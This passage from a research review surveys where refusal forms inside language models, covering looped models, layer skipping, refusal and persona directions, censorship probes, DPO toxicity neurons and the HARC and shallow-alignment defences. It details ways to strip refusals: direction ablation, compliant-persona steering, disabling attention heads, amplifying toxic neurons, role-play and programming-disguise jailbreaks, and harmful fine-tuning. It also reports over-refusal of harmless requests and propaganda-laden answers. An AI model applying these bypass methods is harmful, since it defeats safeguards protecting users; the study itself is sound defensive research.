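A model that refuses everything or refuses nothing has a gap of 0, so the gap measures how well refusals track harm rather than how often the model refuses.

Stopping early also makes the text worse. A model may ramble about a harmful topic without refusing or saying anything useful, and the safety classifier that grades the replies can count this as harmful help. Azizi and colleagues therefore discarded any reply in which more than 25% of the three-word sequences were repeats, or in which more than 2% of neighbouring word pairs were the same word twice. Filtering made their main result smaller. In Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, a version with extra training in reasoning, cutting the loops from four to one lowered the refusal gap by 0.863 before filtering and by 0.694 after.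 The table gives that model's filtered results for 260 harmful and 200 harmless requests, along with its accuracy on 120 school mathematics problems.

| Loops | AUROC of harm probe | Refusal gap | Harmful requests helped with | Maths accuracy | Replies to harmful requests kept by filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.967 | 0.133 | 62.2% | 30.8% | 37.7% |
| 2 | 0.987 | 0.644 | 20.5% | 69.2% | 99.2% |
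| 3 | 0.988 | 0.785 | 5.4% | 79.2% | 99.6% |
| 4 | 0.986 | 0.827 | 3.8% | 77.5% | 100% |

A probe detects harm almost as well after one loop as after four, but wording may account for part of its success because some of the harmful prompts had no matched harmless counterpart. At two loops the model keeps 89% of its maths accuracy but helps with more than five times as many harmful requests. That ratio is large partly because the starting rate was so low. The refusal gap at two loops is still 78% of its full value.

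At one loop, the model kept 16% of its refusal gap and 40% of its maths accuracy. Refusal also fell further than maths in the two other models that Azizi and colleagues compared this way, but the difference was within sampling error. In all three models, harm readings fell much less than refusal. Ouro-2.6B-Thinking gives the cleanest result at one loop, because 96% of its replies to harmful requests passed the filter. It helped with 34.4% of harmful requests, up from 3.5% at four loops.

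The researchers also compared the probabilities of a sentence that begins to comply and a refusal, without generating any text. For harmful requests, Ouro-1.4B-Thinking gave the complying sentence the higher probability in 40.5% of cases at four loops and 77.0% at one. For harmless requests, the figure barely changed, from 76% to 78%. The same check found no effect in Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, so the evidence for that model comes from its generated replies.

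Each loop of an Ouro model is a complete pass through its layers. The result therefore shows that harm can be readable in a network after a full pass while much of its refusal behaviour is still missing, though it does not establish that refusal arises in the late layers of an ordinary transformer.

Azizi and colleagues computed a refusal direction after each loop and compared it with the final one. In Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, the cosine similarity was 0.486 after one loop and 0.910 after two. In Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, which kept more of its refusals, it was 0.842 after one loop. They conclude that the early state contains information about harm, but not yet along the direction that produces refusals.

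Interventions only partly support this. Removing the direction at full depth cut refusals of harmful requests from 95% to 13% in Ouro-1.4B, but only from 98% to 75% in Ouro-1.4B-Thinking and from 95% to 89% in Ouro-2.6B-Thinking. Adding it at one loop substantially improved the refusal gap only in Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, from −0.170 to 0.220, whereas adding a random direction moved the gap only to −0.050. In the other two models, refusals of harmful and harmless requests rose by similar amounts. Removal worked best in Ouro-1.4B and addition in Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, so the results from neither model fully demonstrate that this one direction is what the shallow network lacks.

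### Why an ordinary model breaks down instead

To test whether any model would stop refusing if it had less computation, Azizi and colleagues removed layers from Qwen3-1.7B, an ordinary 28-layer model. With half the layers gone, it solved under 1% of the maths problems, and the grading counted more than 90% of its replies to harmful and harmless requests alike as refusals. Its refusal gap was −0.046. It could no longer answer anything, so it gave no more harmful help than before.

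The likely reason is that each layer in an ordinary model has its own weights, and the output matrix was trained only on what the last layer produces. Removing layers gives the matrix a vector in a format it wasn't trained on. In an Ouro model, every loop ends with the same last layer, so the state after two loops resembles the matrix's usual input.

The researchers also tried removing fewer layers, because comparing a working model with a broken one reveals little. With two layers removed, Qwen3-1.7B kept 89% of its refusal gap and 63% of its maths accuracy, though only 35% of its replies to harmful requests passed the filter. With one layer removed, it kept 97% of its refusal gap and 86% of its maths accuracy, and 98% of those replies passed. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct likewise kept more of its refusal gap than of its maths accuracy. Ordinary models, then, did not lose refusal first.

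### Training refusal into every loop

Training partly determines how late refusal forms in a looped model. Azizi and colleagues trained small sets of extra weights for Ouro-1.4B on the same examples of refusals and useful answers. For the standard version, they applied the training loss only to the output of the last loop. For another, they applied it to the output of one randomly chosen loop for each example.

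Standard training and training at random depths both cut harmful help at one loop from 27.0% to under 1%, but the standard version did so by also refusing 86.5% of harmless requests. Its refusal gap was 0.118, smaller than the untrained model's 0.264, while training at random depths gave a gap of 0.399. Over three training runs, the gap averaged 0.066 for the standard method and 0.430 for random depths, and the two ranges did not overlap.

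Even after random-depth training, the model refused more than half of harmless requests with one loop, so using one loop is of little practical use. Two loops look better, with a gap of 0.701, close to the 0.737 at full depth for the model without this training. Maths accuracy at full depth was 78.3% in the first run, the same as before training, and averaged 75.0% over the three runs.

With standard training, Huginn-0125's rate of harmful help was 19.4% after four loops and 3.1% after 32. Random-depth training kept the rate at or below 4.0% at every depth tested. But at four or more loops, the gap between refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests was slightly smaller than with standard training, so part of the improvement probably came from refusing more harmless requests.

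Ouro's rule for stopping early did not solve the problem, because it gave harmful requests almost no extra loops. At the setting that stops soonest, Ouro-1.4B-Thinking averaged 2.44 loops on harmful requests and 2.40 on harmless ones. Fewer loops also made jailbreaks more effective. At four loops, asking Ouro-2.6B-Thinking to play a character without morals raised the rate of harmful help from 8.0% to 71.7%. With the same request at one loop, the rate was 83.0%.

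### Skipping single layers

Layer-skipping experiments give more direct evidence about depth in an ordinary stack of transformer layers. FlexiDepth is a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct in which a small router decides, for each token, which of layers 17 to 32 to skip. In *SafeDepth*, Li and Harris (2026) found that FlexiDepth gave harmful replies to 41.7% of the requests in WildJailbreak, a set of jailbreak prompts, compared with 8.3% for the original model.

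They then restored the skipped layers at different times. Running the layers only while the model processed the prompt reduced harmful replies to 9.6%, compared with 36.4% when they ran only while it generated the reply. So computation in the second half of the network affects refusal, but mostly before the first word of the reply. Some of the prompt-only reduction came from indiscriminate refusing, since refusals of harmless XSTest requests rose from 12.0% to 27.6%. Restoring the layers throughout resulted in 7.6% harmful replies and 7.2% refusals of harmless requests.

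Restoring one layer at a time showed that depth matters within the second half of the network too. With no layer restored, the model gave harmful replies to 50.0% of the prompts. Restoring either layer 18 or layer 20, both just past the middle of the network, during prompt processing reduced this to 21.9%. Layer 23 reduced it only to 46.9%, and layer 32 made no difference.

Li and Harris also checked whether these layers were needed for recognising harm. A probe at the final input token reached an AUROC of 0.946 at layer 16. At layer 20, the probe classed 62 of 200 harmful prompts as dangerous even though the model then answered them harmfully. The researchers then switched a single later layer on or off during prompt processing. The layer-16 probe clearly identified one prompt, a request for a fake news report about a government disaster, as harmful. The model refused this request when layer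 21 was on but wrote the report when the layer was off.

Such reversals were rare. Skipping one layer turned a refusal into a harmful answer in six combinations of prompt and layer, and running a skipped layer turned a harmful answer into a refusal in one other. In another 170 combinations, the model refused either way. The seven reversals show that recognition at layer 16 does not always settle the response. In the 170 unchanged cases, the response may already have been settled, or several later layers may have contributed to the refusal, so that losing one made no difference.

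Li and Harris used interventions of this kind to train a new router, SafeDepth, to keep the layers that safe replies depend on. With SafeDepth, the model gave harmful replies to 30.2% of the WildJailbreak prompts, fewer than with FlexiDepth but far more than the full model did. It refused only 4.0% of harmless XSTest requests.

### Evidence for a decision near the middle

*Decided Upstream, Written Late* gives the clearest evidence that a response can be largely settled well before the last layer. It studies Sarvam-30B, a 19-layer reasoning model for English and Indian languages. The researchers took harmful requests in Indian languages that the model had answered, added a harm direction at one layer as the model generated each token, and counted how many answers became refusals.

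| Layer where the harm direction was added | Answers turned into refusals |
|---|---|
| 5 | 87% |
| 8 | 93% |
| 10 | 80% |
| 12 | 47% |
| 14 | 29% |

The paper concludes that the model decides whether to refuse or answer at around layers 11 and 12, about 60% of the way through. This is close to the earlier result for Llama, where removing harmful content stopped affecting refusal by layer 16 of 32. The percentages are rough, since the main experiment gave 65% at layer 10, but the fall after that layer is large.

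Part of the fall may come from the size of the intervention. The researchers used the same strength at every layer. At layer 10, the added vector was about 27% as long as the residual stream vector. Residual vectors usually grow with depth, so the same addition may have been smaller relative to the residual stream at layer 14. A sweep that kept the relative size constant would show whether the response was already settled by that layer or the intervention was too small to change it.

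The harm direction had these effects only when the researchers added it at every generated token. A single addition at layer 10 faded before the output and left refusal words no more likely than without steering.

With repeated steering, each token can add a little to the effect. A slightly stronger harm reading can make a word of warning more likely in the model's chain of thought. That word returns to the first layer as input, and later tokens can also attend to the steered activations at earlier positions. Logit lens results give this explanation some support, since words such as "unfortunately" and "harmful" appeared by layer 9 while the model reasoned about requests in Indian languages.

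The single-pass test may also have been too strict. Without steering, the log-probability of refusal words at the output was −38.4, which means their probability was effectively zero. The model was not about to begin a refusal at that token, so even steering that promoted refusal might not have had a visible effect there. The researchers caution that their account may not hold for models that do not write out their reasoning.

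### A writer and an opposer in the last layer

If Sarvam-30B commits near layer 12, the remaining layers still have to produce the words. The model is a mixture of experts: in all but the first layer, many small networks called experts take the place of the single MLP, and only a few of them process each token. To find what writes the refusal, the researchers estimated the effect of each attention or expert update $u$ on the refusal logit $z$ by

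$$\text{effect}(u) \approx u \cdot \nabla_u z.$$

In the last layer, the experts had an effect of +9.5 and attention had an effect of −8.9. The paper calls the experts a writer and attention an opposer.

The researchers then strengthened the writer, weakened the opposer or edited individual heads, and measured how often the model refused harmful requests it had previously answered. To measure side effects, they compared the modified model's perplexity on ordinary text with the original's. A ratio of 2 means that the text is twice as hard for the modified model to predict.

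| Intervention | New refusals | Perplexity relative to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the last layer's attention update | 54% | 1.09 |
| Reduce that update to a quarter | 37% | 1.92 |
| Double the last layer's expert update | 50% | 2.16 |
| Triple the output of the expert that every token uses | 0% | 23.7 |
| Edit the eight highest-ranked heads | 3% | 1.01 |
| Remove the four highest-ranked heads | 0% | 0.94 |
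| Add the harm direction at layer 10 for every token | 65% | not measured |

Halving the opposer gave the best balance of benefit and side effects, and the model then refused only one of 35 harmless requests. Strengthening the writer damaged the text, and the 50% in the table comes from only six prompts with degraded replies. Editing single heads did no better than leaving the model alone. The unedited model refused 3% of the requests, although many of its replies were unfinished when the test ended. The results come from different sets of prompts, so small differences in the table mean little. Reducing the opposer to a quarter of its strength produced fewer refusals than halving it, which is odd because weakening it further should have produced more if attention only suppressed refusals.

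A change in layer 18 turns half of the answers into refusals even though the response is largely settled by layer 12, because the two experiments test different changes. By layer 12, the response has become less sensitive to the harm reading but is still sensitive to the balance between the writer and the opposer. The researchers also halved the opposer throughout generation. A change in the last layer alters the words of the chain of thought, which all the layers then process, so the intervention could have worked partly through the early layers at later tokens.

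In Qwen3-30B-A3B, a second mixture-of-experts model, the same method found a writer at layer 47 and an opposer of equal size at layer 40. As before, weakening the opposer barely changed perplexity. Strengthening the writer across a band of layers raised the refusal rate by 24 percentage points, to 59%, but strengthening it further broke the model.

### How a compliant persona suppresses refusal

Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, argue that the model's persona can stop a refusal after the network has prepared it. They computed a compliant-persona direction by comparing the model's activations when it was instructed to share everything with those when it was instructed to be evasive. Adding this direction at layer 20 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B reduced refusals of 313 harmful prompts from 97.4% to 1.6%. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, refusals fell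 from 69.0% to 31.9%. However, 56% of Llama's replies were neither refusals nor harmful answers, and most of these were incoherent or off topic.

To locate the effect, the researchers left the persona vector in place at layer 20 and tried to restore refusal at other layers. The table shows refusals in Llama.

| Additional intervention | Refusals |
|---|---|
| none | 1.6% |
| add the refusal direction at layer 14 | 2.6% |
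| add the refusal direction at layer 22 | 42.8% |
| add the refusal direction at layers 22 and 24 | 65.5% |
| remove the persona direction at layer 18 | 1.9% |
| remove the persona direction at layer 20 | 96.8% |
| remove the persona direction at layer 22 | 85.9% |
| remove the persona direction at layer 24 | 49.8% |
| remove a random direction at layer 22 | 1.6% |

Zhong and Li added a persona vector at layer 20 and tested the effect of removing it at different layers. Removal at layer 22 still restored most refusals, but removal at layer 24 restored only about half. The added vector therefore needs several layers to suppress a refusal, and at least part of that suppression happens past the two-thirds point of the network. Zhong and Li take the contrast between layers 18 and 20 as evidence of a late window in which persona controls refusal, but this contrast is uninformative because removal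 at layer 18 came before the addition and could not undo it, while removal at layer 20 cancelled it at once.

The evidence that the vector represents a persona is weaker, because some of the evasive instructions told the model outright to refuse, so the comparison was partly between complying and refusing. Zhong and Li found a cosine of only −0.18 between the persona and refusal directions in Llama, and −0.28 in Qwen. That rules out simple cancellation at layer 20, but even directions at right angles can affect each other in later layers. Whatever the vector represents, the experiment shows that a refusal can still be reversed at layer 20 of Llama.

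Khindkar and Povarova found that removing features tied to harmful requests from Gemma-2-9B had the most selective effect at layer 20 of 42. Removing such features at layer 31 also shifted replies from first-person refusals to impersonal warnings, such as calling the request dangerous. This is consistent with middle layers having more influence on whether the model refuses and later layers also shaping how it refuses.

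There may be no sharp boundary between detecting a harmful concept and deciding what to do about it. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) applied the tuned lens to open-ended questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. In all three subjects, the probability of refusal rose gradually with depth. The tuned lens corrects for differences in format between layers, so this gradual rise is less likely to be an artefact than one seen with the logit lens.

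### Does the first sentence of the reasoning settle it?

For a reasoning model, "late" can also mean many sentences into the text. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* tested four such models on 1,946 harmful and borderline prompts. Each model wrote five chains of thought per prompt and five replies per chain, and a grader scored the replies from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full help. If scores differ between chains but not within them, the chain has determined the outcome. For example, if one chain always leads to 0 and another always to 1, the standard deviation is 0.5 across both chains' replies but 0 within each chain.

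Fixing the chain of thought reduced the variation in all four models. In gpt-oss-20b, the average standard deviation within a chain was only 0.003. For at least some prompts, then, the response was not yet settled when the reasoning began. Other prompts led to a refusal every time, particularly in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. For these prompts, the test can't show whether the response was settled at the start or whether each chain of thought led to refusal independently.

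For each of two models, the researchers next selected 32 prompts whose outcome depended almost entirely on the chain. They cut the chains after successive sentences and let the model continue. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model trained to imitate the reasoning of the much larger DeepSeek-R1, the first sentence often settled the outcome.

One prompt asked for instructions on identity theft. When the reasoning began with "someone is asking me how to commit identity theft", the model refused in all 15 continuations. When it began with "I'm trying to figure out how someone might commit identity theft", the average score was 0.98. The same openings had nearly the same effect on a Qwen model trained to imitate the same teacher, with scores of 0.13 and 1.00. Whether the model treats the question as its own or as somebody else's request is at best a partial explanation, because another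 opening that also began "I'm trying to figure out" scored only 0.18 in the Llama model.

In gpt-oss-20b, the outcome became fixed more gradually over the chain of thought. OpenAI trained that model to reason about safety rules before answering, whereas the Llama model learned from examples of another model's reasoning. This difference could explain the contrast, but the models also differ in size and design. Because the prompts were selected for their unstable outcomes, the results do not show how often an opening sentence affects the outcome on ordinary requests.

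Removing a refusal direction made all four models help with harmful requests more often, but it worked less reliably than in ordinary chat models. It also typically reduced performance on harmless reasoning tasks by 5% to 30%. Refusal in these models appears harder to separate from their other abilities.

### A drop just before the answer

Some reasoning models appear ready to refuse throughout their reasoning and then give a harmful answer. Yin, Leong and colleagues (*Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, 2025) trained a probe to predict refusals from the last layer and applied it at every token of the reasoning. In poorly aligned models, the score on harmful requests rose to a plateau similar to that of well-aligned models, then fell sharply at the last few tokens, which form the fixed marker that ends the chain of thought. The drop was larger in deeper layers. Better-aligned models, such as Qwen3-Thinking,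 showed little or no drop, and sometimes a rise, which agrees with the jump in refusal writing just before the answer in other Qwen3 models.

Yin and colleagues interpret the drop as the suppression of an intention to refuse. But the probe was trained only on harmful requests that were refused and ordinary ones that were answered, so it could not learn to distinguish harm from refusal. Its output may have reflected harm during the plateau and the coming behaviour at the final tokens. That would match the earlier finding that activations group by harmfulness at the last instruction token and by behaviour at the last template token. On this reading, the model detected the harm throughout but may never have been about to refuse.

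Yin and colleagues also looked for the components that cause the drop in the refusal score. The end-of-reasoning tokens are the same for every request, so, as with template tokens, differences between requests can reach them only through attention. The researchers therefore applied the probe to each attention head's output separately and found a small group of heads, mostly in deeper layers, that lowered the score. Switching off 3% of the heads brought harmful replies below 10% on two benchmarks. The researchers warn that this may harm other abilities and that other components may compensate for the missing heads.

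Fine-tuning DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B on the 700 examples with the largest drops reduced its harmful replies on JailbreakBench from 32.0% to 5.0%. Fine-tuning it on the full set of about 40,000 examples reduced them to 2.5%.

In this Llama model, the first sentence of the reasoning often settled the outcome, even though the drop came at the very end. These findings are compatible because the opening sentence affects the information that reaches the final tokens through attention. It can make a harmful answer nearly certain if the model continues normally, but an intervention on that attention can still change the answer. Yin and colleagues also found that forcing models to end their reasoning early made the drop smaller and refusals more common, which suggests that the rest of the chain of thought contributes to models answering requests they have recognised as harmful.

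## What does safety training add, and why does it break?

Probes separate harmful requests from harmless ones almost as well in base models as in chat models, and post-training mainly strengthens the writing of refusals. Pretraining seems to teach a model to recognise harm, and post-training how to respond. If so, models that recognise harm similarly well could respond very differently depending on who trained them, and a model could stop refusing and still recognise harm.

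### The same questions, four kinds of reply

Political censorship allows a comparison between developers. Frank put 16 Chinese questions on subjects such as Tiananmen and Tibet to models from four companies. Each model answered every question twice, once normally and once with an unrelated direction removed from its activations. Removing the direction did not change the amount of propaganda. A human reader classified the 128 replies. Some replies fell into several classes, so a row can total more than 100%.

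| Developer and model | Propaganda | Evasive | Factual errors | Accurate | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, Qwen2.5-7B | 94% | 12% | 22% | 3% | 0% |
| DeepSeek, DeepSeek-R1-7B | 78% | 41% | 34% | 0% | 0% |
| Microsoft, Phi-4-mini | 9% | 59% | 19% | 34% | 0% |
| Zhipu, GLM-4-9B | 0% | 3% | 0% | 88% | 12% |

A second reader agreed with the first on every refusal and on most of the propaganda, but much less often on evasion. In all four models, Frank's probes detected political sensitivity even on topics left out of the probes' training. The models therefore gave very different replies even though the probes detected sensitivity similarly in each, although the probes used a separate set of questions.

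Frank concludes that models learn the response in post-training. Comparing finished models can't establish this alone, because developers also use different pretraining text. A model pretrained mostly on official Chinese accounts might repeat them without being trained to do so. GLM-Z1, another Zhipu model, provides better evidence. It answered all 32 of Frank's English questions on these subjects accurately and in detail but refused three of the 16 Chinese ones, so the refusals evidently weren't due to ignorance. Probes detected the topics in Yi-1.5-9B, from the company 01.AI, but the model censored almost nothing. It refused none of the English questions and only about 6% of the Chinese ones. Frank left Yi out of his main results because of problems with its data.

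Counting refusals would have missed most of the censorship. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B (September 2024) refused 6.2% of the Chinese questions, Qwen3-8B (April 2025) refused 25%, and two Qwen3.5 models (February 2026) refused none. An audit based on refusals would have recorded that last change as an improvement, but the average slant of the answers rose with each generation, from 4.33 to 4.83 to 5.00, on a scale where 1 is neutral and 5 is pure propaganda.

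The 25% amounts to only four questions, and an AI judge, Gemini, assigned the slant scores. In a related test, Gemini labelled 43 replies as politically evasive, and a human agreed on only 14 of them. Small differences between scores therefore mean little. But Gemini gave the models about 1.0 on matched questions about Western events, such as the Kent State shootings, so a tendency to score everything as slanted cannot explain scores near 5.

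### Does censorship share the machinery of refusal?

If post-training attaches responses to concepts, it could create one mechanism for everything a model should avoid or a separate one for each subject. Frank compared the direction for political sensitivity with a direction for harmful requests, which he computed from 120 pairs of prompts. In the Qwen, DeepSeek and Phi models, the absolute cosine similarity between the two directions never exceeded about 0.07. In GLM-4, the cosine similarity was 0.93 in early layers and fell to about zero in late ones.

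The GLM result depended on the prompts. When Frank computed the political direction from a broader set of questions, the early cosine fell from 0.93 to 0.16, with an uncertainty range that included zero. In Yi, increasing the number of prompt pairs for the harm direction from eight to 120 lowered the cosine from 0.83 to 0.06. Frank recommends at least 60 to 90 pairs for such comparisons. He also found a cosine of 0.004 between the political directions of Qwen3-8B and GLM-4 and took this as evidence that each developer builds its own mechanism. But separately trained networks have no common coordinate system, so the cosine would probably be near zero even if both had organised the concept in the same way.

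Frank then tried to remove the political direction $\hat v$ from the activations, using

$$x \leftarrow x - \alpha\,\hat v\,(\hat v \cdot x).$$

In Qwen3-8B this stopped the refusals, but the model made up facts. It described Pearl Harbor when asked about Tiananmen, and Waterloo when asked about the Hundred Flowers campaign, a brief period of open criticism in 1950s China. Of 96 replies, 39% described the wrong event, 20% gave a wrong date, 19% were incoherent and 1% were accurate. Frank attributes this to the model storing knowledge of the events along the same direction as their political sensitivity.

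The strength of the intervention may partly explain the wrong events. Setting $\alpha = 1$ removes the activations' component along $\hat v$, but Frank used values from 2 to 20. At $\alpha = 8$, that component is reversed and seven times its original size. Applying the formula to the safety direction produced no wrong events in 48 replies, which seems to support Frank's explanation. But the change is proportional to $\hat v \cdot x$, and political questions presumably have a larger component along the political direction than along the safety direction, so the two interventions may have differed in strength.

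The intervention did not make GLM-4, DeepSeek-R1 or Phi-4-mini substitute other events. Frank says that these models simply answered once he had removed the censorship, but accurate replies rose only from 15 to 17 out of 32 (47% to 53%). The models had seldom refused the questions before the intervention, so it had little to restore.

### Toxic components that survive training

A cleaner test follows one model through training. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, did this with GPT-2 medium, a 24-layer model that continues text and has no training as a chat assistant. They taught it to avoid toxic language with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common post-training method that learns from pairs of continuations. For a prompt $w$, a preferred continuation $y_+$ and a rejected one $y_-$, the loss is

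$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_+ \mid w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_+ \mid w)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_- \mid w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_- \mid w)}\right).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the original, and $\beta$ scales the comparison. The loss falls when training raises the probability of the preferred continuation relative to the rejected one. Lee and colleagues used 24,576 pairs.

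They examined the result neuron by neuron. Apart from constant terms, an MLP update is a sum over its neurons:

$$m(x) = \sum_i \sigma(k_i \cdot x)\, v_i.$$

In this formula, $\sigma$ is the MLP's nonlinear function. The key vector $k_i$ determines when neuron $i$ fires, and the neuron adds the value vector $v_i$ to the residual stream. Some value vectors in GPT-2 made insults and swear words more likely. On prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, training lowered the toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208, yet those vectors barely changed. Small changes spread over earlier layers shifted the residual stream so that their neurons fired less.

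If $k \cdot x$ was 2 for a toxic neuron before training and the shift lowered it to 0.2, the neuron would now add little, but multiplying its key by ten would bring it back to 2. Lee and colleagues did this to just seven neurons, and toxicity returned to 0.458. They concluded that DPO had bypassed the model's ability to produce toxic text rather than removing it.

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), including Andrew Lee, who led the earlier study, kept part of this account and revised the rest in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*. They trained GPT-2 medium, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B with DPO. They then set the 256 most toxic neurons in each original model to their activations after training. This reproduced only 24% of DPO's reduction in toxicity in GPT-2, 17% in Mistral and about 3% in the other two, which suggests that DPO doesn't work mainly by quietening these neurons.

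The rest came from small shifts across all the MLP neurons. After training, slightly more than half wrote less in the toxic direction, and the others wrote more. Yang and colleagues sorted the neurons that wrote less into four groups, by whether their value vectors pointed towards or away from toxicity and whether their original activations were positive or negative. Transferring the trained activations of all four groups lowered toxicity more than DPO had in GPT-2 and Mistral, and almost as much in Llama and Gemma. An effect like this was to be expected, because the groups included every neuron that had shifted away from toxicity and none that had shifted towards it.

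Both studies found that training left the value vectors almost unchanged, so the evidence that toxic components survive is stronger than the evidence that a few of them explain the effect. Amplifying seven neurons can make a model toxic again even if DPO did not work by suppressing them. GPT-2's toxic neurons produce harmful text rather than detect harmful requests, so the experiments support the view that post-training changes how a model responds only by analogy.

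### Two ways for a harmful request to get through

A chat model that answers a harmful request may have failed to recognise the harm, or recognised it but not refused. *HARC* looked for both failures by measuring the harm reading at the last instruction token and the refusal signal at the last template token. The table summarises the results at layer 27 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B for successful jailbreaks and two kinds of ordinary request.

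| Request | Harm reading | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
| Plainly harmful | high | high |
| Harmful, presented as role-play | high | low |
| Harmful, reworded to sound innocent | low | high |
| Harmful, presented as a programming task | low | low |
| Harmless | low | low |

The model recognized role-play requests as harmful but did not refuse them, and it treated harmful requests disguised as programming much like harmless ones. The reworded requests are harder to interpret, because the model answered them despite a high refusal signal. *HARC* argues that suppressing either the harm signal or the refusal signal is enough to make the model answer, but it only measured these signals and did not intervene to test what caused the replies. The pattern was less distinct in Qwen-2.5-7B, where role-play and reworded requests kept moderate to high values on both measures.

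The researchers also measured harm while the model was writing. They averaged the activations over the first 32 tokens of each reply, $\bar x$, and computed a new pair of directions:

$$r_{\text{harm}} \propto \bar x_{\text{harmful answer}} - \bar x_{\text{harmless answer}}, \qquad r_{\text{refusal}} \propto \bar x_{\text{refusal}} - \bar x_{\text{harmful answer}}.$$

By these measures, replies to role-play and reworded requests looked like replies to plainly harmful requests. Replies to requests disguised as programming tasks had weaker harm readings but still differed from replies to harmless requests. So a model that did not detect the harm in a request often had a high harm reading while writing the answer.

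By that point, though, the model has written out the harmful content, which makes it easier to detect from vocabulary alone. The researchers also compared each kind of request at the token where its reading peaked, which favours high values. The finding shows that harm becomes readable during the answer, but not that the model has a mechanism for acting on it.

### Training harm and refusal to rise together

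*HARC* is also the name of a training method, short for Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling. It aims to make the two signals rise together, so that an attack cannot easily suppress one and leave the other. Let $p_{\text{harm}}$ be the cosine between the activations at the last instruction token and the harm direction, and $p_{\text{ref}}$ the cosine between the activations at the last template token and the refusal direction. The losses for harmful and harmless requests are

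$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{harmful}} = \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{ref}}),$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{harmless}} = \max(0,\, p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, p_{\text{ref}}),$$

with a margin $m$ of 0.5. Take a harmful request with $p_{\text{harm}} = 0.6$ and $p_{\text{ref}} = 0.1$. The harm term is zero because 0.6 is already above the margin, while the refusal term is 0.4, so training raises the refusal signal. No term involves both signals. The coupling arises only because the loss raises both on the same requests and lowers both on harmless ones.

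The full method also applies the same losses to the averaged reply tokens, trains the model on example refusals, and heavily penalizes changes to its predictions on harmless requests. The coupling losses act on up to four layers at a time, and these layers settled at 25 to 28 in Llama and 21 to 24 in Qwen.

The researchers tested four kinds of jailbreak with 100 harmful requests each. GPT-4o graded each reply from 1 to 5, and the researchers rescaled the average to run from 0 to 1. This measure of attack success fell from 0.430 to 0.092 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.632 to 0.133 in Qwen-2.5-7B. It is not the share of attacks that succeeded, because a value of 0.25 could mean that a quarter of the replies were fully harmful or that every reply scored 2. Average scores on tests of general ability hardly changed.

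The next table shows how much of the improvement comes from coupling by adding the parts of the method step by step. Attack success is the average for three of the four kinds of jailbreak, and the refusal columns give the share of harmless XSTest requests that the model refused.

| Training | Llama: attack success | Llama: harmless refused | Qwen: attack success | Qwen: harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
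| None | 0.492 | 10.9% | 0.631 | 9.1% |
| Refusal examples | 0.180 | 23.9% | 0.312 | 33.9% |
| Refusal examples and penalty | 0.233 | 6.5% | 0.400 | 9.6% |
| Same, with coupling in the prompt | 0.120 | 3.9% | 0.147 | 5.7% |
| Same, with coupling in the reply | 0.113 | 7.8% | 0.217 | 10.4% |
| Same, with coupling in both | 0.120 | 3.5% | 0.173 | 2.6% |

Refusal examples and the penalty account for about 70% of the total reduction in Llama and half of it in Qwen. Coupling accounts for the rest, and it achieves this substantial gain without the extra refusals that refusal examples cause by themselves. However, coupling in both places did no better against these attacks than coupling in one. The researchers had argued that the reply losses were needed to catch requests whose harm the model misses at first. In these results, the clearest benefit of the reply losses was that combining them with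 the prompt losses led to fewer refusals of harmless requests.

HARC was least effective against programming disguises, reducing their success rate only from 0.350 to 0.290 in Llama and from 0.417 to 0.340 in Qwen. *HARC* attributes this to the weak harm signal that such requests produce, which leaves the coupling little to amplify. Results were similar in larger models. In Llama-3.1-70B, average attack success fell from 0.618 to 0.064 but was still 0.242 for programming disguises.

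The tests covered only prompt-based attacks, none of them designed with knowledge of the defence. An attacker who can change the weights has a much easier task. In Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuning on about 160 harmful examples brought attack success back to its level before HARC training, about as quickly as it undid ordinary refusal training. Circuit Breakers, a defence that changes activations on harmful requests more broadly, partly resisted fine-tuning on up to about 400 examples.

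### Safety in the first few tokens

Some of this fragility may come from the part of the reply that safety training changes. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared base and safety-trained versions of Gemma and Llama 2 and found that they differ mostly in the first few tokens of the reply. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' predictions at each position $t$ of a reply $y$ to a request $x$:

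$$D_t = \sum_v \pi_{\text{safe}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{safe}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

The sum runs over the vocabulary, and $D_t$ is zero if the two models make the same prediction. When $D_t$ is large at the start of a reply and small afterwards, researchers call the safety training shallow. "Shallow" refers to position in the generated text, not to the number of layers.

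Shallow safety training leaves the model open to attacks that control how the reply begins. Once the reply has started to answer the request, a model with ordinary safety training continues it much as the base model would. This could also help explain why the model rarely stops in the middle of an answer, even when the harm reading is high.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) offers a mathematical explanation. Base models tend to continue a text in the way it began, which the paper calls autoregressive consistency. Suppose a developer trains a base model on the reply "I cannot help with that". For each token, the training signal on the correct token's logit is the gap between its current probability and 1. If the model gives "I cannot" a probability of 0.01 as an opening, the gap there is 0.99. Once those words are in place, the model may already give "help" a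 probability of 0.95, so the gap is only 0.05. Nearly all the learning therefore happens at the opening. The paper derives this pattern for DPO and for supervised fine-tuning, which imitates example replies, and shows that later training steps do not correct it. It suggests training on replies where consistency leads to harm, so that the training signal is large at later tokens too.

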